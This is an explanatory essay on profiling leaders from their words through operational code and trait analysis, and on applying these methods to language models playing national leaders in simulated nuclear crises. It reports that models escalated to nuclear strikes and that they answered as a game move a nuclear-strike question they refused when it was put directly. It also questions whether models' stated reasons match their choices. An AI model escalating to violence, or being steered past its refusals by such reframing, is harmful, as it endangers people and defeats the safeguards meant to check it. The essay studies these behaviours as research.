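# Profiling the belief systems AI agents express when acting as state leaders

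## What it means to profile a leader, and how language models come to play one

Profiling at a distance means inferring a person's beliefs or traits from their recorded words, without meeting or testing them. Political psychologists use it to study political leaders, and software now does most of the scoring. In recent years, researchers have also put large language models, the kind of AI system behind ChatGPT and Claude, in charge of fictional countries in simulated crises. The models write at length about their reasons for each move. The same software could score that writing and produce a profile that looks just like a politician's, but it is much less clear what that profile would describe.

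For *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), Kenneth Payne, a professor of strategy at King's College London, ran a tournament of simulated nuclear crises. One move illustrates the difficulty. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 was playing the president of a nuclear power whose rival meant to overthrow the government. By turn 19 of 20, the president's side was losing territory. The model wrote that "endgame logic dominates", that a weak reply would leave the country open to coercion and "coup dynamics", and that it would hit military targets while avoiding population centres. From a menu of options, it picked an Expanded Nuclear Campaign, which meant several tactical nuclear strikes with a threat of strategic ones to follow.

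If an analyst scores that page as if a president had spoken it, the scores might describe GPT-5.2. They might equally describe the president in the model's instructions, whom Payne had written as cautious, intellectual and firm. Or they might mostly describe the scenario, since the briefing already included the danger of a coup and a warning that in the face of national annihilation "all options must be considered". A human president plays a part too, but remains the same person from one crisis to the next, while a model can be given a new biography each time.

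### Why anyone reads leaders from their words

Analysts profile leaders from their words because they can't get serving heads of government to take personality tests. Academics and agencies such as the CIA have long worked this way, according to Kesgin and McCormick (2025), in *Introducing the American Women Political Leaders’ Operational Codes Dataset*. Early studies were psychobiographies, which interpreted one leader's life at a time. Analysts now apply fixed coding rules to a body of speeches to produce scores that can be compared across leaders.

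A leader's score means little on its own, so analysts compare it with the average for a norm group, a set of leaders meant to represent the typical leader. Whether the score counts as high or low depends on which group they choose. Kesgin and McCormick built a new norm group from 52 American women politicians because the existing groups consisted almost entirely of men.

Profiling leaders this way assumes that what they say reflects how they think about the world, and that how they think guides what they do. The scores describe only rhetoric if the first assumption is false, and opinions that do not affect policy if the second is false.

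Researchers profile presidents from a distance because they can't readily question them. Anyone with access to a language model can question it directly and repeatedly, so profiling it from its in-game writing needs a different justification. One is that models sometimes refuse to answer direct questions. *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026) reports that several models, Claude Sonnet in particular, refused when asked outright whether to launch a nuclear strike, but all nine models in the study engaged when the same decision was presented as a move in an academic game. Another is that the opinion a model gives a researcher may not match how it acts late in a war it is losing. Question-and-answer tests do exist. Scale AI's *Introducing NDM Bench* (2026) presents one on nuclear policy, made with the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank.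 But these tests measure only how a model answers questions, while a crisis game records what it writes as it runs a war.

### What a model does when it plays a president

A language model learns from large amounts of text and then writes its output piece by piece in response to a prompt, which is simply the text it receives. The pieces, or tokens, are words and fragments of words. At each step the model gives every candidate token *i* a score *z<sub>i</sub>*, and the software converts the scores into probabilities:

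*p<sub>i</sub>* = exp(*z<sub>i</sub>* / *T*) / Σ<sub>j</sub> exp(*z<sub>j</sub>* / *T*)

The model then draws one token at random according to those probabilities. When the temperature, *T*, is near zero, it almost always draws the top-scoring token. Higher temperatures make unlikely tokens more likely to be drawn. The model adds the drawn token to the text and computes the next one from all the text so far.

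The same prompt can produce different answers, so any reasoning a profiler reads is one sample of many the model might have written. A model computes its choice from the text that comes before the choice, including any reasons it has already written, so reasons written afterwards cannot have influenced the choice in this way. Here, "rationale" means any text in which a model states its reasons for an action, whether before or after choosing it.

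In a leader game, the prompt usually has a fixed part, which gives the role and the rules, and a part that changes each turn with the news. The prompt includes a leader brief, which describes the kind of leader the model is to play. Payne wrote two of these briefs. President Alpha is young, Harvard-educated and worried about looking weak after early setbacks abroad, with a moderate tolerance for risk. Premier Beta rose from humble origins, has a high tolerance for risk, and is "unpredictable, cunning, dramatic, pragmatic, ambitious". Payne took inspiration from the American–Soviet rivalry of about 1958 to 1962, and the two leaders clearly resemble Kennedy and Khrushchev. *Snow Globe Multi Player AI System* (2025), an article from the CIA's journal, describes a similar practice in a wargame that paired six human players with AI agents, each with a predetermined temperament.

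Wording from these briefs turns up in the models' rationales. Claude Sonnet 4, a model from Anthropic, attributed one move to "my cunning and pragmatic nature", repeating two of the five adjectives on Premier Beta's list. The same can happen with opinions about the rival. Early in one game, GPT-5.2 described the opposing leader, played by Google's Gemini 3 Flash, as given to "erratic, dramatic gestures" with a "dangerously high risk tolerance". The intelligence summary in President Alpha's brief already calls that leader erratic, mentions dramatic gestures, and rates the risk tolerance as "dangerously high", and GPT-5.2 cites the rival's "leadership profile" as its source. Payne nevertheless includes this among characterisations that "emerged organically". An analyst who scored the passage for the model's view of its opponent would in large part be scoring text that Payne wrote.

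### Nation agents: the 2024 simulations

*Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) describes an earlier experiment in which language models played countries rather than individual leaders. Eight "nation agents" each decided military and foreign policy for a fictional country named after a colour. The same language model ran all eight agents in a given simulation, which lasted 14 turns of one day each. Every turn, an agent wrote private reasoning of under 250 words, then chose up to three actions, plus any number of messages, from a fixed list of 27 that ran from trade agreements to nuclear attack.

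Rivera and colleagues measured the outcome with scores that the agents never saw. They sorted the actions into six grades of severity and gave grade *x* a score of 2<sup>*x*</sup> − 4. The scores are −2 for de-escalation, 0 for the status quo, 4 for posturing, 12 for non-violent escalation, 28 for violent escalation and 60 for nuclear escalation. An agent's escalation score for a turn is the sum of its actions' scores, and the main figure is the average across the eight agents.

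The team tested five models from three starting situations and ran each combination ten times, mostly at a temperature of 1.0. All five models escalated at the start. GPT-3.5 escalated the most, with its average escalation score rising from 10.15 to 26.02 in a scenario with no initial conflict. But runs of the same set-up diverged, and some scores jumped by more than half in a single turn, so it is risky to profile a model from one game. According to *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026), a 2025 study found similar results in 12 newer models.

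Rivera and colleagues also collected the models' private reasoning, but they looked through it for telling passages rather than coding it systematically. The most quoted passage comes from GPT-4-Base, a version of GPT-4 without the later training that makes models follow instructions and avoid harm. It justified a nuclear attack partly with the words "We have it! Let's use it." The quote is a vivid example, but it comes from a single run.

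In this design, a separate model, GPT-3.5, narrated the consequences of each day's actions, and its narration fed into the next day's prompts. Matlin (2026), in *Position*, warns about open-ended wargames in which model-written text determines both what an actor attempts and what happens as a result. An agent that comes to sound threatened in such a game may be responding to gloomy narration, which makes its own beliefs harder to profile.

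### Payne's tournament

Payne replaced the eight nations with two leaders and used fixed rules to determine the results. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash each played each rival six times and a copy of themselves once, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns. The seven scenarios included a test of alliance credibility, a race for minerals, fear of a first strike and a threat to the regime. Nine games were open-ended, capped at 40 turns, and the other twelve had deadlines of 12 to 20 turns.

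Each turn has three steps, and the model receives its own output from the earlier steps word for word before it starts the next.

1. In the reflection step it assesses the situation, the rival's credibility, and both sides' skill at forecasting and at judging each other.
2. In the forecast step it predicts the rival's next action, states its confidence, and rates the risk of having misread things.
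3. In the decision step it produces a signal, which is the intention it announces, and an action, which may be something else. It must also explain how the action fits the forecast.

Both sides move at once, so neither sees the other's choice before making its own. A memory panel shows the rival's signals and actions from the last five turns, and major betrayals stay on record for longer.

The actions come from a ladder of 30 options that Payne adapted from the nuclear strategist Herman Kahn. Eight are concessions, from a symbolic one to complete surrender, one restores the starting positions, and the other 21 climb through protests, sanctions and conventional war to nuclear strikes on the enemy's capital and cities. Each option has a hidden value between −95 and 1,000, but the models see only verbal descriptions, so they have to infer each option's severity from the wording. Territory then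 shifts towards whichever side chose the higher rung, roughly in proportion to the gap, and a lead of 5.0 points wins outright. Because these rules reward escalation, a rationale that favours it may reflect either a hawkish outlook or an understanding of the game.

Payne also added accidents. Once an action reaches the nuclear rungs, there is a 5 to 15 per cent chance that the simulation replaces it with one that is one to three rungs higher. Only the side that suffers the accident knows it was one. *Strategic nuclear war twice as likely to occur by accident*, a critique on the forum LessWrong, points out that the accidents only ever escalate, and that the 46 that occurred produced two of the tournament's three all-out nuclear wars. The objection is sound, and it matters for profiling. One of those two accidents changed GPT-5.2's move on turn 19. The model chose a campaign worth 725 on the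 ladder and the accident rule raised it to 1,000, yet some of the paper's footnotes list 1,000 as the model's choice. Anyone comparing rationales with actions therefore needs to recover the action the model chose before any accident changed it.

*Where Does AI Escalation Come From?* (League and Dawson, 2026) used a different design from Payne's. Its AI players wrote their own moves instead of choosing from a menu, and they set their own goals. They kept finding ways out of the crisis until one side was given an explicit objective, after which nuclear weapons were launched. League and Dawson ran each version only a few times and say they cannot tell which difference from Payne's design mattered.

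Newer models have since replaced all three that Payne used, as Payne expected, so the findings about particular models are a record of early 2026. The design is still useful, and so is the amount of text. The three models wrote about 780,000 words of reasoning (760,000 in Payne's shorter account, *Shall we play a game?* (2026)), an average of about 260,000 each. Kesgin and McCormick have 775,649 words for 52 politicians, or roughly 15,000 each.

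### Four kinds of text

A profiler who put all those words in one file would mix kinds of documents that analysts of human leaders usually keep separate.

| Text | What the model writes | Who reads it | Nearest human counterpart |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Private reflection | Judgements of the crisis, of itself and of the rival | The same model, in later steps | A private memo |
| Forecast | The rival's expected move, with confidence and reasons | The same model, in the decision step | An intelligence estimate |
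| Public signal | An announced intention, a conditional warning and a short statement | The rival, from the next turn | A speech |
| Explanation of the choice | A justification of the action against the forecast, and a private rationale | The researcher | Notes on a decision |

The public signal is the closest match to the material behind existing norm groups. Most operational code research uses prepared public speeches, and Kesgin and McCormick, who work in that tradition, left out interviews and debates. But a signal is also meant to influence a rival, and Payne's models often acted against their own signals. The forecast is almost entirely about the other side, so it should be better evidence of how a model views opponents than of the strategy it favours. Private reflection is closest to what profilers of human leaders want and almost never get. However, its topics come from Payne's list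 of questions, so a model that discusses credibility every turn does so because the prompt includes a question about it each time.

The order of writing is again a problem when we look for a leader's reasons in the explanation of its choice. Rivera and colleagues had their agents reason before acting. Payne's description of the decision step lists the action first, then the justification and the private rationale. If the models wrote them in that order, they wrote the passage that most resembles a reason for the move after they had stated the move.

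Whether a profile from any of these texts means anything depends on whether it is stable, predictive and faithful. A profile is stable if the same model gets the same scores when the wording, role, scenario or random sample changes. Stability can't be assumed, since GPT-5.2 went from restraint to nuclear strikes when Payne's scenarios had deadlines. A profile is predictive if an analyst can use the model's stated rationales to predict which action it will choose, and faithful if the stated reasons are the ones that produced the choice. A model could get the same scores in every game and act exactly as its rationales suggest, even if a different process, which it never wrote down, produced its choices.

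## Operational code analysis and how it reads beliefs from verbs

An operational code is a leader's beliefs about the nature of politics and the best means of reaching political goals. Analysts now estimate it by counting verbs, sorted by who performs the action and how friendly or hostile it is. Formulas then turn the counts into scores for ten beliefs. The formulas are simple enough to work through by hand, and they show that some scores measure something much narrower than their names suggest.

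### From the Politburo to a coding scheme

After the Second World War, the US government wanted help understanding how Soviet leaders negotiated. Nathan Leites took up the problem at RAND, an American research organisation. In *The Operational Code of the Politburo*, Leites (1950) worked out the Bolsheviks' political strategy from the writings of Lenin and Stalin. A book version followed in 1951.

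The political scientist Alexander George thought the approach would work for any leader. George (1967), in *The "Operational Code"*, reduced it to general questions that every political leader has to answer somehow, and he published the argument as a journal article in 1969. There are ten questions. Five concern philosophical beliefs, numbered P-1 to P-5:

- Is political life basically harmonious or full of conflict, and what are one's opponents like?
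- Can one be optimistic about achieving one's aims?
- How predictable is the political future?
- How much control can one have over events?
- How large a part does chance play?

The other five concern instrumental beliefs, I-1 to I-5:

- What is the best approach to choosing goals?
- How does one pursue them most effectively?
- How does one calculate and limit risk?
- When is the best time to act?
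- What use are the different means of getting one's way?

George wanted analysts to answer these questions from whatever they could find, including speeches, writings and biographies. Ole Holsti later sorted leaders' answers into six types of belief system, which Stephen Walker reduced to four. But Dyson and Parent (2018) point out in *The operational code approach to profiling political leaders* that such profiles often rested on little evidence and depended on who was interpreting it.

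In *Systematic Procedures for Operational Code Analysis*, Walker, Schafer and Young (1998) offered a replacement, the Verbs in Context System (VICS), a set of rules for turning a leader's verbs into scores. They tested it on Jimmy Carter, whose scores were consistent across issues for three years, then shifted after the Soviet Union invaded Afghanistan. His views of the Soviet Union and of other actors changed, but his support for human rights did not.

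### Coding a sentence

A coder works through a speech one verb at a time.

1. Find a verb and its subject. Keep the verb if it is transitive, meaning that it acts on an object, as in "we support the talks".
2. Mark the subject as self or other. "I", "we" and the speaker's own country count as self, and everyone else counts as other.
3. Decide whether the action is cooperative or hostile, and whether it consists of words or deeds.
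4. Give the verb a value from −3 to +3. Deeds get the most extreme values because they have greater consequences than words.

| Category | Value | Words or deeds | Invented example |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Punish | −3 | Deeds | We bombed their airfields. |
| Threaten | −2 | Words | We threatened them with sanctions. |
| Oppose or resist | −1 | Words | We reject their claim. |
| Appeal or support | +1 | Words | We support the ceasefire. |
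| Promise | +2 | Words | We promised them aid. |
| Reward | +3 | Deeds | We freed their prisoners. |

Dyson and Parent code a line from a book of interviews with Vladimir Putin published in 2000: "We are using force against the bandits, not the people." The subject is self and the verb describes a hostile deed, so the sentence scores −3. They also record the tense and the target. Neither enters the formulas directly, but they use the target to help decide the sentence's topic, in this case terrorism and Chechnya.

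In the early studies, people coded the verbs by hand. Walker, Schafer and Young (1999), in *Presidential Operational Codes and Foreign Policy Conflicts in the Post-Cold War World*, trained their coders for about six hours each, until they agreed on 90 per cent of judgements. Most researchers now use Profiler Plus, a rule-based program that applies the scheme automatically, which makes the coding repeatable. Dyson and Parent say that automation removes concerns about human judgement, but people still wrote the rules, and a rule that misclassifies a verb will do so every time.

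### The formulas

The formulas count verbs whose subject is self separately from verbs whose subject is someone else. "Share" means the fraction of verbs in the relevant set.

| Score | Belief | Formula |
| --- | --- | --- |
| P-1 | Nature of political life | Others' cooperative share minus their hostile share |
| P-2 | Optimism about one's aims | Mean value of others' verbs, divided by 3 |
| P-3 | Predictability of the future | 1 minus the index of qualitative variation for others' verbs |
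| P-4 | Control over events | Self verbs divided by all verbs |
| P-5 | Role of chance | 1 minus (P-3 × P-4) |
| I-1 | Strategy | Self's cooperative share minus its hostile share |
| I-2 | Tactics | Mean value of self's verbs, divided by 3 |
| I-3 | Acceptance of risk | 1 minus the index of qualitative variation for self's verbs |
| I-4a | Flexibility between cooperation and conflict | 1 minus the absolute difference between self's cooperative and hostile shares |
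| I-4b | Flexibility between words and deeds | 1 minus the absolute difference between self's word and deed shares |
| I-5 | Use of each means | Self's share in each of the six categories |

P-1, P-2, I-1 and I-2 run from −1 (hostile or pessimistic) to +1 (cooperative or optimistic), and the other scores run from 0 to 1. Walker and colleagues use the same formulas in their 1999 paper but label the scores D, C and S.

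The index of qualitative variation measures how evenly the verbs spread over the six categories. Imagine pairing every verb with every other verb and counting the pairs whose members fall in different categories. The index is that count divided by the largest count possible for the same number of verbs. For a large set of verbs, the fraction of mixed pairs is 1 − Σ*p*<sup>2</sup>, where *p* is the share in each category. With an even spread over six categories it reaches its maximum of 5/6, so

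index = (1 − Σ*p*<sup>2</sup>) ÷ (5/6) = 6(1 − Σ*p*<sup>2</sup>) / 5

The index is 0 if every verb falls in one category and 1 if all six categories have equal shares.

These formulas measure much less than George wanted to know. He asked how a leader chooses goals, but I-1 gives only the balance of friendly and hostile verbs, not what the goals are. P-3 is supposed to show whether a leader thinks the future is predictable, but a speaker who describes other countries as always doing the same kind of thing will score high even without mentioning the future. P-4, the control score, is just the proportion of verbs that have the speaker's own side as their subject.

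### A worked example

Suppose an invented president gives a speech about a border crisis, and a coder finds 50 transitive verbs in it.

| Subject | Punish | Threaten | Oppose | Appeal or support | Promise | Reward | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Self | 1 | 3 | 4 | 8 | 2 | 2 | 20 |
| Others | 6 | 9 | 6 | 6 | 0 | 3 | 30 |

The instrumental scores come from the 20 self verbs, of which 12 are cooperative and 8 hostile.

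- I-1 = 12/20 − 8/20 = 0.20.
- I-2: the values add up to 8 + 4 + 6 − 4 − 6 − 3 = 5. The mean is 5/20 = 0.25, and dividing by 3 gives 0.08.
- I-3: the squared shares add up to 0.245, so the index of variation is 6 × 0.755 / 5 = 0.906, and I-3 = 0.09.
- I-4a = 1 − (0.60 − 0.40) = 0.80.
- I-4b: 17 verbs are words and 3 are deeds, so the score is 1 − (0.85 − 0.15) = 0.30.
- I-5: appeal 0.40, oppose 0.20, threaten 0.15, promise 0.10, reward 0.10, punish 0.05.

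Most of the philosophical scores come from the 30 verbs about others, of which 9 are cooperative and 21 hostile.

- P-1 = 9/30 − 21/30 = −0.40.
- P-2: the values add up to 6 + 0 + 9 − 6 − 18 − 18 = −27. The mean is −0.90, and dividing by 3 gives −0.30.
- P-3: the squared shares add up to 0.22, so the index of variation is 6 × 0.78 / 5 = 0.936, and P-3 = 0.06.
- P-4 = 20/50 = 0.40.
- P-5 = 1 − (0.064 × 0.40) = 0.97.

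An analyst would read the P scores as the president's picture of the world. In that picture, other actors are mostly hostile (P-1), the country has poor prospects of achieving its aims (P-2), and nobody can tell what the others will do next (P-3). The president's own side takes less than half of the actions (P-4), and chance plays a very large role (P-5). P-5 adds no new evidence, since it is one minus the product of P-3 and P-4. It also tends to be close to 1 for everyone, because the product of two fractions is smaller than either one.

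The I scores describe how the president prefers to act. The strategy is somewhat cooperative (I-1) and the tactics are mild (I-2). The president switches readily between cooperation and conflict (I-4a) but relies far more on words than on deeds (I-4b).

I-3 is the hardest to interpret. The low score of 0.09 means the president spreads actions over many categories, which analysts read as caution about risk. Walker and colleagues reason that a leader who concentrates on cooperative acts accepts the risk that others will take advantage. But a leader who only punished would score 1.0, the same as one who only rewarded, so I-3 has to be read alongside I-1.

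I-5 is the most concrete index. In the speeches Walker and colleagues sampled, rewards made up 43 per cent of Bill Clinton's self verbs and promises 16 per cent. George H. W. Bush's figures were 20 and 33 per cent, so he talked less than Clinton about what his government was giving and more about what it would give.

### Reading Putin against other leaders

An I-1 of 0.20 makes the invented president very hostile compared with real leaders, although the score looks mildly friendly on its own. A typical score is well above zero because most politicians talk about their own side as helpful and reasonable.

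Dyson and Parent used two norm groups in their study of Putin, one of eleven leaders of mainstream countries who held power during the same period and one of five leaders of what they call rogue states. They collected everything Putin said on 13 foreign policy topics in speeches and interviews from his first day as acting president until the end of 2016, a total of 1,057,709 words. They divided the text by topic and year into 168 files and averaged the scores.

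| Score | Invented president | Putin | Mainstream leaders | Rogue leaders |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| P-1 Nature of political life | −0.40 | 0.48 | 0.48 | 0.15 |
| P-2 Optimism | −0.30 | 0.27 | 0.27 | 0.05 |
| P-3 Predictability | 0.06 | 0.18 | 0.14 | 0.10 |
| P-4 Control | 0.40 | 0.34 | 0.26 | 0.18 |
| P-5 Chance | 0.97 | 0.94 | 0.96 | 0.98 |
| I-1 Strategy | 0.20 | 0.66 | 0.60 | 0.35 |
| I-2 Tactics | 0.08 | 0.32 | 0.28 | 0.16 |
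| I-3 Acceptance of risk | 0.09 | 0.34 | 0.19 | 0.21 |
| I-4a Cooperation/conflict flexibility | 0.80 | 0.31 | 0.40 | 0.34 |
| I-4b Words/deeds flexibility | 0.30 | 0.44 | 0.49 | 0.33 |

Most of Putin's scores are typical of a mainstream leader. His P-1 and P-2 match the mainstream averages to two decimal places, and his strategy score is slightly more cooperative than average. Dyson and Parent conclude that he held broadly mainstream beliefs, but he was exceptionally hostile when he talked about terrorism, so his overall average combines two quite different ways of talking. They note that Dyson had described the same split in a 2001 profile that used no counting, and they take the agreement as a sign that the technique is robust. The agreement would be stronger evidence if someone else had written the earlier profile.

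Their second conclusion is that Putin is preoccupied with control. They connect this with his time as a KGB officer in Dresden in 1989, when crowds threatened the building he was in and he could get no orders from Moscow. The evidence from his verbs is a P-4 score of 0.34, against 0.26 for mainstream leaders, meaning that Putin or Russia was the subject of about a third of the coded verbs, while other leaders' own side was the subject of about a quarter. That difference could reflect a drive for control, or it could come from interviewers who kept asking him what Russia was going to do. His biography makes the first explanation plausible, but the score fits both.

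The gap on I-3 is probably smaller than it looks. Applying the formula to Putin's average share in each category gives about 0.25, not 0.34. Averaging scores from many separate files raises the result, because the verbs in one file on one topic tend to cluster in fewer categories, and a file with few verbs can look concentrated by chance. In the extreme case, the single sentence about bandits scores 1.0, the maximum.

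Dyson and Parent also used the scores to ask whether Putin was a strategist or an opportunist, which no operational code score measures directly. They reasoned that if he had intervened in Ukraine under a long-standing plan to resist the West, he should have expressed hostility beforehand. His P-1 score when speaking about the United States, the European Union and NATO averaged 0.54 before 2014, friendlier than the mainstream norm, and 0.22 from 2014 to 2016. NATO accounted for only 2.8 per cent of his foreign policy speech, less than China did. They concluded that his complaints about NATO expansion were a justification he adopted afterwards.

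The timing is evidence against the idea that Putin had been openly building a case for war. It is weaker evidence against a hidden plan, since a careful strategist would have good reason not to sound hostile in advance. Dyson and Parent support their reading by citing Michael McFaul, a former US ambassador to Russia, who recalled that NATO expansion did not come up in private meetings either. They also accept that a collection of private speech, if one were available, might change their results.

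In *The psychology of war*, Consuelo Thiers later used their scores as a baseline for two speeches on Ukraine that Putin gave in the week before the invasion of February 2022. He had become more hostile and more pessimistic, his sense of control had fallen substantially, and his preferred strategy had moved from cooperation to conflict. She concludes that his beliefs had changed radically. But she compared two speeches on one subject with an average over 13 subjects and 17 calendar years. Dyson and Parent had already found that his scores depend heavily on the topic and that he had turned more hostile after 2014. Some of the change she found must therefore come from the choice of speeches, and a comparison with Putin's earlier speeches on Ukraine would have been fairer.

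A norm group also has to be coded with the same procedure as the leader under study. In the hand-coded speeches from the 1990s, Bush and Clinton both score 0.63 on I-3, more than three times the average for Dyson and Parent's mainstream leaders. This gap more likely comes from a difference in procedure than from such a large change in leaders' attitudes to risk within a couple of decades.

### From scores to preferred outcomes

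Some researchers also use the scores to predict what a leader wants from a conflict. They model a conflict as two sides that can each escalate or back down, which gives four possible outcomes. If both back down, they settle. If both escalate, they are in deadlock. If only one escalates, that side dominates and the other submits.

Walker's Theory of Inferences about Preferences assigns each leader a ranking of these outcomes based on whether the leader's P-1, I-1 and P-4 scores are above or below the norm group's average. The rankings for Walker's four types of belief system are as follows, from best outcome to worst.

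| | Lower sense of control | Higher sense of control |
| --- | --- | --- |
| More cooperative than the norm | Settle, deadlock, dominate, submit | Settle, dominate, deadlock, submit |
| More hostile than the norm | Dominate, settle, deadlock, submit | Dominate, deadlock, settle, submit |

Compared with the average for Dyson and Parent's mainstream leaders, the invented president is more hostile on both P-1 and I-1 and has a higher control score. The predicted ranking is therefore dominate, deadlock, settle, submit, which puts victory first and compromise third even though the president uses more friendly verbs than hostile ones.

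In *Dominating the Superpower*, Canbolat and Dyson (2023) used this theory to explain why the United States failed to stop North Korea from building nuclear weapons. They collected sentences in which leaders of one country talked about the other, ran them through Profiler Plus, and compared the results with a norm group of 255 leaders. Clinton, George W. Bush and Barack Obama all scored as more cooperative than the norm, with a roughly average sense of control. The three North Korean leaders, from Kim Il-sung to Kim Jong-un, were far more hostile than the norm and had a lower sense of control. Kim Il-sung scored 0.50 below the average on P-1 and 0.55 below it on I-1.

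According to the resulting rankings, the two countries were playing different games. The American presidents ranked settlement first and assumed that North Korea did too. On that assumption, if the United States escalates, North Korea should see that deadlock is worse than a deal and back down, and both sides should then settle. Canbolat and Dyson match this sequence to the crisis of 1993 and 1994, when the United States considered a military strike, Jimmy Carter went to Pyongyang, and the two governments signed an agreement to freeze North Korea's nuclear programme.

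In this account, North Korea's leaders were playing a prisoner's dilemma in which they ranked domination first, then settlement, deadlock and submission. Escalating was therefore their better choice whatever the United States did. They would get domination instead of settlement if the United States backed down, and deadlock instead of submission if it didn't. So North Korea could pretend to settle while continuing to work on the bomb.

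The account fits the broad history, but Canbolat and Dyson already knew that history when they made the match, and they describe their narrative as heavily stylised. Oddly, the ranking for the American presidents also puts deadlock above domination. The paper defines deadlock as North Korea continuing its weapons programme despite American threats, and domination as North Korea giving in and stopping. Clinton can hardly have preferred deadlock, since the paper quotes him as writing that he was determined to prevent a North Korean arsenal "even at the risk of war".

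The ranking depends on which differences from the norm the analyst counts. Canbolat and Dyson treat Clinton's control score, 0.07 above the average, as equal to it, but they treat Bush's P-1 score, also 0.07 above the average, as more cooperative than the norm. If they had counted Clinton's control score as high, his ranking would have been settle, dominate, deadlock, submit, which is much easier to believe.

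## Leadership trait analysis and how it reads traits from word choice

Leadership trait analysis (LTA) scores seven traits from a leader's choice of words and combines them into a leadership style. The political psychologist Margaret Hermann developed it to study what operational code analysis mostly leaves out, such as whether a leader listens to advice or pushes against limits on their power. Kaarbo (2018), in *Personality and International Politics*, describes LTA as a composite of beliefs, motives, traits and style.

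### The seven traits

Each score is the number of times a marker appears divided by the number of times it could have appeared, so a leader doesn't score higher just for talking more. The averages below come from 87 heads of state, the norm group in Hermann's 2003 chapter "Assessing Leadership Style".

| Trait | What raises the score | Out of | Average |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Belief in one's ability to control events | Verbs that show the leader or the leader's group planning or starting an action | All verbs for what the leader or group does | 0.44 |
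| Need for power | Verbs for attacks, threats, accusations, unrequested help, attempts to control or win over others, and concern for reputation | All verbs for what the leader or group does | 0.50 |
| Conceptual complexity | Words that allow for shades of grey, such as "possibility", "trend" and "for example" | Those words plus words of certainty, such as "absolutely" and "irreversible" | 0.44 |
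| Self-confidence | "I", "me", "my", "mine" and "myself" where the speaker starts something, speaks as an authority or receives approval | All uses of those pronouns | 0.62 |
| Task focus | Words about getting things done, such as "plan", "achievement" and "proposal" | Those words plus words about feelings and relationships, such as "appreciation" and "suffering" | 0.59 |
| Distrust of others | References to outsiders that express doubt, suspicion or unease | All references to people outside the leader's group | 0.41 |
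| In-group bias | References to the leader's own group that praise it, stress its strength or insist on defending its identity | All references to that group | 0.42 |

Some of these trait names suggest more than the word counts measure. A leader can raise a complexity score by saying "possibly" more often, without weighing any more considerations. An offer of unrequested help counts toward need for power in the same way as a threat, on the theory that both are attempts to influence someone.

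### A worked example

Suppose a journalist asks the invented president from the border crisis how things are going, and the president answers:

> I ordered the convoy to halt. There is a possibility that their commanders misread our patrols, and the trend this week is calmer. The attack was absolutely wrong, and we will certainly answer it. My generals gave me several options, for example a wider buffer zone, and I chose the second. The opposition blames me. My plan has approximately a month to work.

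For conceptual complexity, the coder finds four words or phrases that leave room for doubt or variety ("possibility", "trend", "for example", "approximately") and two that express certainty ("absolutely", "certainly"). The score is 4/6 = 0.67.

For self-confidence, the coder checks each first-person singular pronoun.

- "I ordered", "I chose" and "my plan" count, because the president is starting something or deciding.
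- "My generals", "gave me" and "blames me" do not.

The score is 3/6 = 0.50. The "we" in "we will certainly answer it" doesn't enter the calculation at all.

This president scores high on complexity and a little below average on self-confidence compared with Hermann's heads of state. But the answer is far too short to support a profile. If the president had said "certainly their commanders misread our patrols", the complexity score would have fallen to 0.50, below the 0.56 cut-off for a high score.

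### Hermann's rules on material

For each profile, Hermann asks for at least 50 interview answers of at least 100 words each. The answers should span the leader's time in office, come from different settings and audiences, and cover a range of topics. Otherwise the profile may reflect only one difficult month or one subject. Topic can matter even within a leader's current job. To see how much, Fouquet and Brummer scored eleven populist leaders separately on domestic and foreign policy.

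Margaret Hermann, who developed leadership trait analysis, prefers spontaneous answers to prepared speeches. Speechwriters draft speeches and aides revise them, while a leader answering a question has less time to choose the words. Operational code researchers prefer prepared speeches because, according to a view that Kesgin and McCormick cite, they give more insight into a leader's beliefs. An analyst who follows both sets of advice to profile the same leader therefore needs two collections of text.

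Hermann also requires that a leader's scores be compared with those of a norm group. She counts a score as high when it is more than one standard deviation above the group's average, which for self-confidence means above 0.81. The norm group is sometimes regional or national, because a leader who sounds boastful in one political culture may sound ordinary in another.

### From traits to leadership styles

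Hermann combines the traits by asking how a leader responds to constraints, how open the leader is to information, and what motivates the leader.

Need for power and belief in control indicate whether a leader respects or challenges constraints such as hostile legislatures and cautious allies. Leaders who are low on both traits work within constraints and look for compromise. Leaders who are high on both challenge them, and Hermann expects these leaders to be skilled at direct and indirect influence. Those with high belief in control but low need for power challenge constraints too openly and succeed less often. Leaders with high need for power but low belief in control prefer to exert influence behind the scenes.

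A leader's scores for conceptual complexity and self-confidence show whether the leader is open or closed to information. A leader who scores higher on complexity than on self-confidence, relative to the norm group, is open. One who scores higher on self-confidence is closed, and tends to look for information that supports a decision already made. Leaders who score high on both count as open, and those who score low on both as closed.

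**Motivation.** Task focus shows whether a leader is driven mainly by the problem or by relationships with the people involved. Separately, Hermann uses distrust and in-group bias to judge how threatening the leader finds the world.

The combinations give eight styles:

| Constraints | Information | Driven by the problem | Driven by relationships |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Challenges | Closed | Expansionistic: extends the leader's and the state's control | Evangelistic: recruits others to a mission |
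| Challenges | Open | Incremental: keeps room for manoeuvre and avoids obstacles | Charismatic: persuades others to act on the leader's agenda |
| Respects | Closed | Directive: steers policy personally, within the rules | Consultative: checks that important people won't object |
| Respects | Open | Reactive: works out what the situation allows | Accommodative: reconciles differences and shares responsibility |

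The invented president is open to information, but the analyst would need the other scores to choose among the four open styles.

Kaarbo describes Stephen Dyson's study of Tony Blair, who took Britain into the Iraq war as prime minister. Blair scored high on need for power and belief in control and low on complexity. Dyson linked those scores to an activist foreign policy, a habit of framing issues in binary terms, and a preference for making decisions in a small circle. These traits concern how Blair made policy, which an analyst could not infer from his balance of friendly and hostile verbs.

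Sorting leaders into types throws away a lot of information, however. A recent software package shows how much can depend on small differences. Mukaigawara and Kertzer (2026), in *leadeR*, offer a free program that scores text on both LTA and operational code analysis. Its manual, *Profiling Leaders at a Distance* (2026), includes made-up scores for three speeches by one leader:

| Trait | First speech | Second speech | Third speech | Mean | Cut-off |
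| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Need for power | 0.45 | 0.52 | 0.48 | 0.48 | 0.50 |
| Belief in control | 0.40 | 0.48 | 0.43 | 0.44 | 0.44 |
| Complexity | 0.60 | 0.55 | 0.58 | 0.58 | 0.56 |
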